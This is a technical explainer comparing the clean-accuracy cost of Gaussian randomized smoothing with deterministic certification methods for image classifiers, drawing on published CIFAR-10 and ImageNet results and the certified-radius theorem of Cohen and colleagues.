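# The accuracy cost of randomized smoothing compared with deterministic certification

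## Clean accuracy, certified radius and the two kinds of guarantee

Randomized smoothing is a method of making an image classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. It belongs to the study of certified robustness, which grew out of a discovery about neural networks in the early 2010s. An attacker can usually take an image that a network labels correctly and compute a change, too slight for a person to notice, that makes the network label it wrongly. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. Most early defences were training methods that withstood existing attacks but failed against better ones. A certificate is instead a proof that no change up to a stated size alters the classifier's answer for a given image.

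A classifier with certificates tends to label fewer unaltered images correctly than a similar classifier trained without them. Randomized smoothing loses accuracy because it classifies noisy copies of the image, while deterministic methods lose it because they restrict the network. Which loses less depends on the dataset, how the size of a change to the image is measured, and how large a change the certificate has to cover.

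### Clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy cost

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. The certified radius of an image is a distance around it within which the prediction provably does not change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of certified networks, point out that such a proof establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network that is confidently wrong about an image can have a large certified radius there. The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the model labels correctly and with a certified radius of at least r. At radius 0 it equals clean accuracy.

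The table gives the certified radius of each prediction that two models make on an invented test set of ten images, and marks the wrong predictions.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 (wrong) | 0.2 (wrong) |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 (wrong) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 (wrong) |

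Both models label eight images correctly, so both have a clean accuracy of 80%. At radius 0.5, Model A has a certified accuracy of 50% and Model B has 0%. At radius 0.25, Model A still has 50%, but Model B has 70%. Model A's prediction for image 9 stays the same within a distance of 0.7, but it is the wrong class, so it doesn't count toward certified accuracy at any radius.

Now suppose that an undefended network classifies nine of the ten images correctly. The accuracy cost of a certified model is the undefended network's clean accuracy minus its own, which is 10 points for both Model A and Model B. At radius 0.5, however, Model A certifies half the images and Model B certifies none, so an accuracy cost means little without the corresponding radius.

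The measured loss of clean accuracy also depends on the choice of undefended model. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, reports results for one convolutional architecture trained with and without certification in mind on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The ordinary version had a clean accuracy of 91.27%, and the best certified version at the smaller of the two radii had 78.82%, a loss of about 12.5 points. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a large pretrained classifier with 97.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Measured against that classifier, the same certified model's loss is about 19 points. The first comparison isolates the effect of certified training, while the second also includes the effect of using a smaller network.

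Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's robustness. When a method fails to certify an image, either an adversarial perturbation exists or the method is too weak to rule one out. Mao and colleagues evaluated networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images altered by an attack. One of these had a clean accuracy of 88.67%, and strong attacks failed on 72.41% of the test images. Its certified accuracy was still about zero, because the verification program could not finish any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds each. The network may well be robust, but proving it takes too much computation to be practical.

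### The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms

An image is a list of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is a list of d changes to those numbers. Its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, the maximum of |δ_i|. An ℓ2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the example of an ℓ2 radius of 1, which on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale permits a change of 255 in one pixel, 80 in each of ten, 25 in each of a hundred or 8 in each of a thousand. An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every value at once, each by up to the limit.

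An ℓ2 guarantee can be converted into an ℓ∞ guarantee. If every |δ_i| is at most ε, then the sum of squares is at most dε², so the ℓ2 norm is at most ε√d. A perturbation that moves every value by exactly ε, up or down, reaches that length. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε (the set of all perturbations with ℓ∞ norm up to ε) therefore fits inside the ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d and inside no smaller ℓ2 ball. So a proof for ℓ2 radius r is also a proof for ℓ∞ radius r/√d.

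The factor √d is large for common image datasets. CIFAR-10 images have 32×32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072 and √d ≈ 55. ImageNet images, at the usual 224×224 pixels, have d = 150,528 and √d ≈ 388.

| Dataset | d | √d | ℓ2 radius that covers ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ2 radius that covers ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.43 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388.0 | 3.04 | 12.17 |

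Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise naturally yields ℓ2 certificates. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey and benchmark of certified robustness, reports that the best known way to get ℓ∞ certificates from the class frequencies that smoothing measures is to divide the ℓ2 radius by √d, where d is the input dimension. This is workable on CIFAR-10 for small ℓ∞ radii, but on ImageNet even an ℓ2 radius of 3, near the top of what smoothing papers report, converts to an ℓ∞ radius slightly below 2/255.

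Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to ℓ2 also gives a small radius. Any perturbation with ℓ2 norm up to ε also has ℓ∞ norm up to ε, so an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees the same radius in ℓ2, about 0.031. This is less than a quarter of 36/255, the smallest ℓ2 radius in common use.

### Smoothing, bound propagation and Lipschitz networks

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary model, the base classifier f, into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f predicts most often on copies of the image with Gaussian noise added to every pixel value. The noise lowers accuracy because f has to classify damaged images. Increasing its standard deviation σ allows larger certified radii but destroys more of the image.

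Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, an outer bound on the network's outputs for all inputs in the allowed region. It certifies an image when the predicted class has the highest score everywhere inside that bound. Accuracy is lost because the computed bounds are wider than the true range of outputs, and training a network to keep them narrow makes it fit the data somewhat less well.

The architecture of a Lipschitz network limits the change in its output to a known multiple of the change in its input, so a certified radius can be computed directly from the gap between its two highest scores. This constraint lowers clean accuracy because the network can represent only functions that change slowly, and separating two similar classes may require one that changes quickly.

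### Deterministic and probabilistic certificates

Li and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of guarantee by how a verification program handles an image that has an adversarial perturbation inside the allowed region. A deterministic method never certifies such an image, while a probabilistic method certifies it with probability at most α, a small number that the user picks in advance. The chance comes from the program's own random sampling, not from the image.

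Bound propagation and Lipschitz networks give deterministic certificates. Gaussian smoothing gives probabilistic ones, because nobody can compute exactly how often a neural network returns each class over all possible noise. Cohen and colleagues estimate this by drawing 100,000 noisy copies of each image and counting the classes. They then put a lower confidence limit on the winning class's share and turn that limit into a radius. They set α to 0.001, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that the radius returned for an image is too large. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, this allows at most ten false certificates on average, or 0.1 points of certified accuracy. They therefore call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy, and found the difference from a rigorous bound negligible when α is small.

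Sampling's practical drawbacks are larger than its statistical ones. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on one graphics card, while a Lipschitz network needs a single pass. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if every sampled noisy copy is assigned the same class, a finite sample cannot rule out that a small fraction of copies would be classified differently, and certifying a radius of four times σ takes about 100,000 samples. Plain prediction needs far fewer, but the procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which counts as an error. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000, so a smoothed classifier's measured clean accuracy depends slightly on the number of samples.

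A deterministic certificate rests on a proven theorem, but the program that computes it can still be wrong. Brau and colleagues report that other researchers formally checked a certifier for Lipschitz networks and found flaws in the standard implementation. One demonstration model had certificates for 98.42% of the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, even though there were many adversarial examples within that distance. More generally, the common routine for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant can cause such errors because it approaches the true value from below. If it is stopped early, the constant is too small and the certified radius is too large.

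Smoothing can also give deterministic guarantees in some settings. Li and colleagues describe a discrete noise distribution that gives deterministic certificates against ℓ1 perturbations, where the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes. No such method has replaced sampling for Gaussian noise and ℓ2 perturbations. The survey benchmarks deterministic and probabilistic methods separately because their guarantees mean different things. This seems overcautious for comparing accuracy, since an error allowance of 0.1 points is tiny beside the gaps between methods. Differences in norm and radius distort comparisons far more.

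### Customary radii

Each line of research has settled on its own radii.

| Method | Norm | Dataset | Radii usually reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz networks | ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 (0.14, 0.28, 0.42) |
| Lipschitz networks | ℓ2 | ImageNet | 36/255, and recently 1 |
| Randomized smoothing | ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 to 1, sometimes beyond 2 |
| Randomized smoothing | ℓ2 | ImageNet | 0.5 to 3 |
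| Bound propagation | ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 8/255 |
| Bound propagation | ℓ∞ | MNIST | 0.1, 0.3 |

The same radius can be trivial on one dataset and severe on another. Li and colleagues note that at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 an attacker can turn any image uniformly mid-grey, so the radius of 0.3 used on MNIST is more than half the radius at which no classifier could succeed. Nobody reports certified accuracy near 0.3 on colour photographs, where 8/255 (0.03) is already hard.

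A model's certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, so figures at different radii are not comparable. Clean accuracy also depends on the radius, because designers train a model for the radius at which they intend to report it. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports results on ImageNet for two versions of the same two-billion-parameter Lipschitz architecture that differ only in their training settings. The version for radius 36/255 has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at that radius, while the version for radius 1 has 41.0% and 22.4%. One of the smoothed ImageNet classifiers from 2019 also has a clean accuracy of 57%, but this does not show that smoothing and Lipschitz constraints reduce accuracy equally, because the smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1, about seven times the radius for which the Lipschitz network with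 57.0% was trained.

Smoothing papers usually train several models with different noise levels and report the best model's result at each radius. Plotted against the radius, these results form a best-σ curve, and no single model attains all of it. In the main ImageNet table of Cohen and colleagues, for example, the results at four radii come from three models. Pairing the clean accuracy of the model trained with the least noise with the certified accuracy of the one trained with the most would combine results that no single model achieves. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by reporting each certified accuracy alongside the clean accuracy of the same model.

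Certification is slow, so Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet test images and Carlini and colleagues 1,000. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 points for 500 images and 1.6 for 1,000, so a lead of one or two points between smoothed classifiers may come from the choice of test images, even when norm, radius and model all match.

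## Gaussian smoothing in 2019 and the price of each noise level

The clean accuracy of a smoothed classifier depends on its base classifier and on the noise level σ. Its certified radii also depend on the theorem used to convert class frequencies under noise into a distance. Three research groups proved such theorems in 2018 and 2019, each stronger than the one before. A stronger theorem gives larger radii for the same predictions, with no further loss of clean accuracy.

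### Certificates from noise before 2019

The earliest smoothing certificate came from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics from a database without exposing any one person's record. A differentially private computation adds enough noise that changing one record alters the probabilities of its outputs only by a bounded amount. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. The same bound limits how far a change to the image within a given radius can move the network's average scores under noise. If the top class's lead is too large for such a shift to erase, no attacker within that radius can change the prediction.

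PixelDP (Lecuyer et al., 2019) produced the first certified classifiers for ImageNet, but their clean accuracy fell steeply as the noise increased. The undefended network had a clean accuracy of 77.5%. With noise set for attacks of ℓ2 norm 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, clean accuracy was 68.3%, 57.7% and 37.7%. The noise's standard deviation is about 2.5 times the attack size, so the mildest setting corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.25, although PixelDP added the noise after a first layer and not to the pixels. At that setting, the network lost nine points of clean accuracy and had a certified accuracy of 59% at a radius of 0.09, which covers a change of 23 brightness steps out of 255 in a single pixel value.

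Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced the privacy argument with one based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and obtained larger radii from the same class frequencies. They also trained the network to give similar outputs for an image and its noisy copy. On CIFAR-10 they reported 80.5% clean accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, compared with 68.8% and 58.7% for the best deterministic method they compared against.

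### The 2019 theorem

Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier f returns class A, its most frequent answer, on a noisy copy of the image x. Let p_B be the probability of the runner-up, class B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier g returns A for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. It is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1 at 0.84 and 2.33 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. If the only answers are A and B, then p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it applies to networks of any size and design.

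Suppose σ is 0.25 and f returns A on 99% of noisy copies and B on the rest. The formula of Lecuyer and colleagues gives a radius of 0.14, that of Li, Wang and colleagues gives 0.48, and the 2019 formula gives 0.58. The classifier and its clean accuracy are the same in all three cases.

### The worst case is a linear classifier

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of the perturbed image x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. We know only that f returns A on a share p_A of the cloud around x. Cohen and colleagues looked for the function consistent with this that gives A the smallest share of the shifted cloud.

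The worst-case f follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful statistical tests. At any point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original one equals exp(δᵀz/σ²) times a constant, so the ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. To make A as unlikely as possible under the shifted cloud, the worst-case f returns A where this ratio is lowest, at the points furthest in the direction opposite δ. Those points fill a half-space, so the worst-case f is a linear classifier with a boundary perpendicular to δ.

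This boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from x, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Moving the cloud by a vector δ with ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖ brings its centre ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations closer to the boundary, so A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). That share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius.

In the example with σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away. A perturbation of norm 0.25 can move the input one standard deviation closer, which leaves A with at least about 91% of the noisy copies. At norm 0.5 this lower bound falls to about 63%, and at 0.58 it reaches 50%, where the guarantee ends. With more than two classes, the same argument also gives an upper bound on B's share, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), and R is the norm at which the two bounds are equal.

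### What tightness means here

For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed version changes its answer. R is therefore the largest ℓ2 radius certifiable from these two probabilities alone. Certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about f or training an f with a higher p_A. Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm because the perturbations that the theorem covers form exactly an ℓ2 ball.

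For a particular network, the certified radius can still be much smaller than the robust radius, which is the true distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan et al., 2020), a paper on training smoothed classifiers, distinguishes the two.

Cohen and colleagues constructed an extreme case with a single input number and σ = 1, in which f returns "no" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "yes" everywhere else. At x = 0, about 54% of noisy copies fall outside the interval, so g returns "yes" with a certified radius of 0.1. But any move away from 0 puts fewer copies inside the interval, so g returns "yes" for every input and its robust radius is infinite. Widening the interval slightly can bring the certified radius arbitrarily close to zero. Some of the accuracy that smoothing appears to lose may therefore be due to a failure to prove robustness that exists, although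 the theorem can't be used to determine how much.

### When more noise gives a larger radius

The radius is proportional to σ only while p_A stays the same, and more noise usually lowers p_A. If σ doubles, the radius grows only if Φ⁻¹(p_A) stays above half its original value. For the image with p_A = 0.99 at σ = 0.25, p_A must stay above 0.88 at σ = 0.50. The table gives this threshold for other images.

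| p_A at σ = 0.25 | Certified radius | p_A needed at σ = 0.50 for the same radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

When the noise level doubles, images that f classifies almost perfectly under light noise can lose several points of p_A and still gain radius. An image at 60% can lose only five points before its radius shrinks, and ten before the correct class loses its majority. If the correct class's share drops below one half and a single rival takes the rest, g mislabels the image and clean accuracy falls. Doubling the noise therefore reduces accuracy mainly on images that were already hard for f, while the easy ones gain radius.

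Li, Wang and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that the best σ is not obvious, because a larger σ increases one factor in the formula for the certified radius but tends to lower the classifier's confidence.

### The CERTIFY procedure and its ceiling

Cohen and colleagues call their sampling procedure CERTIFY. It works as follows.

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies of the image, 100 in their experiments, and take the most frequent class as the guess for A.
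2. Classify a fresh and much larger set of n copies, the 100,000 mentioned earlier, and count how many return A.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit on p_A from that count, one that exceeds the true value with probability at most α.
4. If the limit is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

The two samples are separate because the class that leads in a sample also tends to have an inflated share there. A hundred copies are enough to guess the top class, since f usually gives most of its answers to one class. The procedure sets p_B to 1 minus the limit on p_A instead of estimating it, as though one other class received all the remaining answers. Cohen and colleagues observed that this is usually close to the truth. When it is not, the radius is smaller than the theorem allows, and an image whose top class receives less than half the answers gets no certificate.

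The confidence limit costs little in ordinary cases. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies return A, the limit is about 0.989, and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.57 where a known p_A of 0.99 would give 0.58. The cost is larger when every copy returns A. If the true share were p, all n copies would agree with probability pⁿ, so the limit is the value at which pⁿ = α, namely α^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 this is 0.99993, and no image can have a certified radius above

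σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)) ≈ 3.8σ.

More samples raise this ceiling only slowly.

| Noisy copies, n | Largest certifiable radius at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

The formula gives nearly 220,000 copies for a radius of 4σ, so the earlier figure of about 100,000 is right only as an order of magnitude.

At a given σ, every image whose noisy copies all receive the same label has the same largest certified radius, so these images all stop counting toward certified accuracy at once. A plot of certified accuracy against radius therefore slopes down gently and then drops straight to zero. With 100,000 copies, the drop occurs at a radius of 0.46 for σ = 0.12, 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.91 for σ = 0.50 and 3.81 for σ = 1.00.

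### Accuracy at each noise level

For CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues used a 110-layer residual network as the base classifier, trained a separate copy on noisy images at each σ, and certified the full test set. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at each ℓ2 radius.

| σ | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
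| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

Successive doublings of the noise lower clean accuracy by 6, 11 and 19 points, while the gains in certified accuracy shrink. Going from σ = 0.25 to 0.50 adds 7 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.75 and 22 points at radius 1. Going from 0.50 to 1.00 lowers clean accuracy by 19 points and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 9 points, and it adds at most 6 points at any radius in the table. On CIFAR-10, that change makes sense only for users who care about radii well above 1.

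For ImageNet the base classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network.

| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

On ImageNet, doubling σ from 0.50 to 1.00 lowers clean accuracy by 13 points, compared with 19 on CIFAR-10, and lowers certified accuracy at radii 1.0 and 1.5 by only three or four points. Larger images keep more of their content under the same noise per pixel, which is relevant to the later proofs about high dimension.

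The undefended networks of Lecuyer and colleagues reach 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.5% on ImageNet. Compared with these, accuracy at σ = 0.25 is nearly 20 points lower on CIFAR-10 and about 10 points lower on ImageNet. At σ = 1.00, it is nearly 50 points lower on CIFAR-10 and about 33 points lower on ImageNet. These differences are accurate only to within a few points because the undefended networks have different architectures from those in the two tables.

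Comparison with the older ImageNet result also shows how much the better theorem helped. At a comparable noise level, clean accuracy was 68.3% in 2018 and 67% in 2019. Certified accuracy was 59% at radius 0.09 for the 2018 network and 49% at radius 0.5 for the 2019 network, a drop of ten points at a radius more than five times as large. The networks are not the same, but Cohen and colleagues also applied all three formulas to one ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, and theirs gave the highest certified accuracy.

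Zhai and colleagues split the images that lower certified accuracy into those the classifier gets wrong and those it gets right but with too small a radius. The next table does this for the CIFAR-10 models at radius 0.5, counting abstentions as wrong. Its second column gives Φ(0.5/σ), the share of noisy copies that must return the correct class for the certificate to reach 0.5.

| σ | Share of copies needed | Certified at 0.5 | Right, but radius too small | Wrong |
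|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 99.998% | 0% | 83% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 97.7% | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| 0.50 | 84.1% | 43% | 23% | 34% |
| 1.00 | 69.1% | 34% | 13% | 53% |

At σ = 0.12, the share required for a radius of 0.5 is above the 99.993% that 100,000 samples can establish, so no image qualifies, however well f classifies it. As σ rises, the required share falls and fewer correct predictions fall short of the radius, but more predictions are wrong. These effects nearly cancel between σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50, where certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is nearly the same. The σ = 0.25 model labels 11 points more of the unaltered images correctly, so it is the better choice when no larger radius is needed.

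Smoothing compared well with deterministic methods in 2019. Cohen and colleagues tested it against the strongest deterministic method they could find for the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10, represented by the small residual networks its developers had released. Smoothing the 110-layer network gave higher certified accuracy at every radius. Smoothing a network with the same small architecture gave higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attributed this advantage to the deterministic training, which had constrained the networks so heavily that many of their weights became zero.

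### Reading the best-σ curve

The highest entries in the columns of the CIFAR-10 table are 83, 61, 43, 32, 22, 17 and 14%, which together form the best-σ curve. The model with σ = 0.12 is best at radius 0, the one with σ = 0.25 at radius 0.25, and the one with σ = 0.50 at radii 0.5 and 0.75. Two models tie at radius 1, and the model with σ = 1.00 is best at larger radii.

The model with 83% clean accuracy cannot certify any image beyond a radius of 0.46, and the model with 14% certified accuracy at radius 1.5 labels only 47% of unaltered images correctly. Li, Wang and colleagues remarked that increasing the noise with the size of the attack would work better, but that the defender does not know this size in advance.

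The ImageNet summary table in the main text of Cohen and colleagues lists one result under the wrong model. It pairs 19% certified accuracy at radius 2 with σ = 0.50 and 57% clean accuracy. The full results in their appendix show 0% at radius 2 for that model and 19% for the σ = 1.00 model, whose clean accuracy is 44%. The appendix must be right, because radius 2 exceeds the maximum of 1.91 for σ = 0.50. The summary table therefore understates the clean accuracy lost for a radius of 2 by 13 points.

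Part of that loss comes from the limited number of noisy samples. The model with σ = 0.50 could begin to certify a radius of 2, which is four times its σ, with about 220,000 noisy copies per image, a little over twice the number used. Its certified accuracy there could not exceed the 29% it has at radius 1.5, and might be much lower. But if it were near 19%, it would come with 57% clean accuracy instead of 44%. The points where one σ overtakes another on a best-σ curve therefore depend on the number of samples as well as on the classifiers.

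### Smoothing a linear classifier costs nothing

Cohen and colleagues showed that adding noise does not lower the accuracy of a two-class linear classifier, although the tables might suggest that noise always does. This classifier computes a score wᵀx + b and returns one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Gaussian noise is equally likely to raise or lower the score, so more than half of the noisy copies stay on the same side of the boundary as x, however large σ is. The majority vote therefore always agrees with the original classifier, so g and f are the same function and have the same clean accuracy.

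The certified radius is also independent of σ. The share of copies that stay on the correct side is p_A = Φ(D/σ), where D = |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖ is the distance from x to the boundary. The theorem then gives R = σ × D/σ = D, the exact distance to the nearest input with a different answer. For an image at distance 0.6, p_A is 99.2% at σ = 0.25 and 72.6% at σ = 1.00, and the radius is 0.6 both times. Only the limit on the radius that sampling can certify makes the result depend on σ. At σ = 0.12 the image lies five standard deviations from the boundary, but 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 0.46.

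In the linear case, f makes many more errors on individual noisy copies as σ grows, but the vote still recovers the original answer because a flat boundary between two classes keeps the correct class in the majority. The 36 points of clean accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 between σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.00 must therefore come from something a two-class linear model lacks, such as curved boundaries, additional classes, or a network's difficulty in learning from noisy images.

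## Why noise lowers accuracy, and what training under noise won back

Noise lowers the accuracy of a smoothed classifier in two ways. Heavy noise makes images of different classes look alike, so even the best possible base classifier mislabels many noisy copies. Majority voting also shrinks the regions of image space that the base classifier assigns to each class, because many noisy copies of an image near the edge of a small region land outside it. Better training can offset some of the shrinking but cannot recover information the noise destroyed.

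### Information lost in the noise

Suppose ten images, one from each of ten classes, are all an ℓ2 distance of 2 from each other. If we pick one at random and add Gaussian noise to it, the best guess at the original is the image nearest to the noisy copy. This guess is right 99.97% of the time at σ = 0.25, 88% at σ = 0.50 and 48% at σ = 1.00, and no base classifier can be right more often.

At σ = 1.00 the correct class gets 48% of the votes and still wins easily, because the other nine classes share the remaining 52%. But CERTIFY abstains because the top class has less than half of the votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that a radius computed from the top two classes' shares can still certify such an image. In this example the full 2019 formula gives a radius of 0.76, while the nearest point at which the answer should change is at distance 1.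 Some of the accuracy loss at high noise levels is therefore due to the one-half rule and not the noise itself.

An image's correct class can lose the vote outright when many images of another class lie nearby. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) modelled a base classifier trained on noisy copies of images. At any point, their model returns the class whose noisy copies have the highest total density there. They proved that every set of training images has a threshold noise level, below which the classifier can reproduce every possible labelling of those images and above which some labellings become impossible.

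The proof labels one image −1 and the rest +1. At the −1 image, its own noise cloud is at peak density, and another image at distance D contributes exp(−D²/2σ²) times as much. The classifier outputs +1 there once the other images' contributions add up to more than the image's own. If 49,999 other images all lay at distance D, as they might in a training set the size of CIFAR-10's, this would happen at σ = 0.21D. With only two, it would happen at σ = 0.85D. At σ = 1.00, the classifier therefore misclassifies the −1 image if tens of thousands of others lie within about 4.6 of it, or if two lie within about 1.2.

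This theorem is limited evidence about why accuracy falls on real photographs, because it shows that noise makes some labelling impossible to fit, which need not be the true one. The proof uses a labelling in which one image's label differs from those of all the images near it. Gao and colleagues tested the effect on MNIST images with randomly assigned labels, so similar images often had different labels. Over 30 trials, networks trained without noise fitted the random labels perfectly, and training accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased. Similar images share a label much more often in real data, so the same noise should reduce accuracy less. The theorem applies most directly to unusual images of one class that resemble many images of another.

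### How voting shrinks a decision region

A majority vote can go wrong even when the base classifier labels every image correctly. Suppose f returns class A inside a strip of half-width w, measured along one direction in image space, and class B everywhere else. For an image on the strip's centre line, the share of noisy copies that stay inside the strip is 2Φ(w/σ) − 1, which exceeds one half only if w is greater than 0.67σ. If the strip is narrower, the smoothed classifier returns B everywhere. In the interval example of Cohen and colleagues, the half-width was 0.61 at σ = 1, just below this threshold.

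The smoothed strip narrows before it vanishes. For a strip with a half-width of 0.25:

| σ | Copies of a central image inside the strip | Certified radius at the centre | Half-width after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 96% | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 68% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 0.33 | 55% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 38% | none | 0 |

A linear classifier has only one boundary, so voting does not lower its accuracy. The strip has a second boundary that also removes votes from A, so every image between the old and new edges changes from A to B. More noise also reduces the certified radius for the strip.

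Regions that are bounded in every direction shrink much faster in high dimension. Suppose f returns A within distance ρ of an image and nowhere else. Noisy copies of that image lie about σ√d away, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, almost all copies are between 13.5 and 14.2 away. If ρ were 14.2, f would return A on 97% of them, but if ρ were 13.5, it would do so on only 2%. To certify even the largest radius possible at this noise level, 0.95, the base classifier has to return the right class on noisy images nearly 15 times as far away.

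Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, proved general versions of these results. With c classes, a class can win with as little as 1/c of the votes, so they counted a point as belonging to A if A received at least that share. If a class's region fits inside a ball of radius ρ, its smoothed region fits inside a smaller ball when σ exceeds ρ√c/√(2(d − 1)) and vanishes when σ exceeds ρ√c/√d. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For two classes, a ball of radius 1 and d = 50, the second formula gives 0.20, but they found numerically that the ball vanishes at 0.141, which is 1/√50.

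They also proved that regions contained in a cone shrink along its axis by an amount proportional to σ. Such a region never vanishes, because it widens without limit. With two classes, this shrinkage happens to any region inside a cone narrower than a half-space. With more classes, the cone must be narrower. Its half-angle must be below 83° for CIFAR-10's dimension and number of classes, and below 75° for ImageNet's. These cones are still very wide, so the condition is easy to meet.

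### How far the constructions fit real networks

Networks trained without noise behave roughly as the ball example predicts. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and measured its accuracy on each class, then did the same for networks trained on noisy images.

| σ | Trained without noise: lowest, middle and highest class | Trained with noise: lowest and highest class |
|---|---|---|
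| 0 | 78%, 91%, 96% | – |
| 0.12 | 0%, 15%, 100% | 68%, 93% |
| 0.25 | 0%, 0%, 72% | 55%, 89% |
| 0.50 | 0%, 0%, 98% | 42%, 82% |
| 1.00 | – | 21%, 73% |

At σ = 0.50, the network trained without noise correctly labels nearly all images from one class but none from more than three-quarters of the classes, which suggests that it gives almost every image the same label. ImageNet networks lose accuracy more gradually, with median per-class accuracy falling from 78% to 52% at σ = 0.12, 10% at σ = 0.25 and 0% at σ = 0.50.

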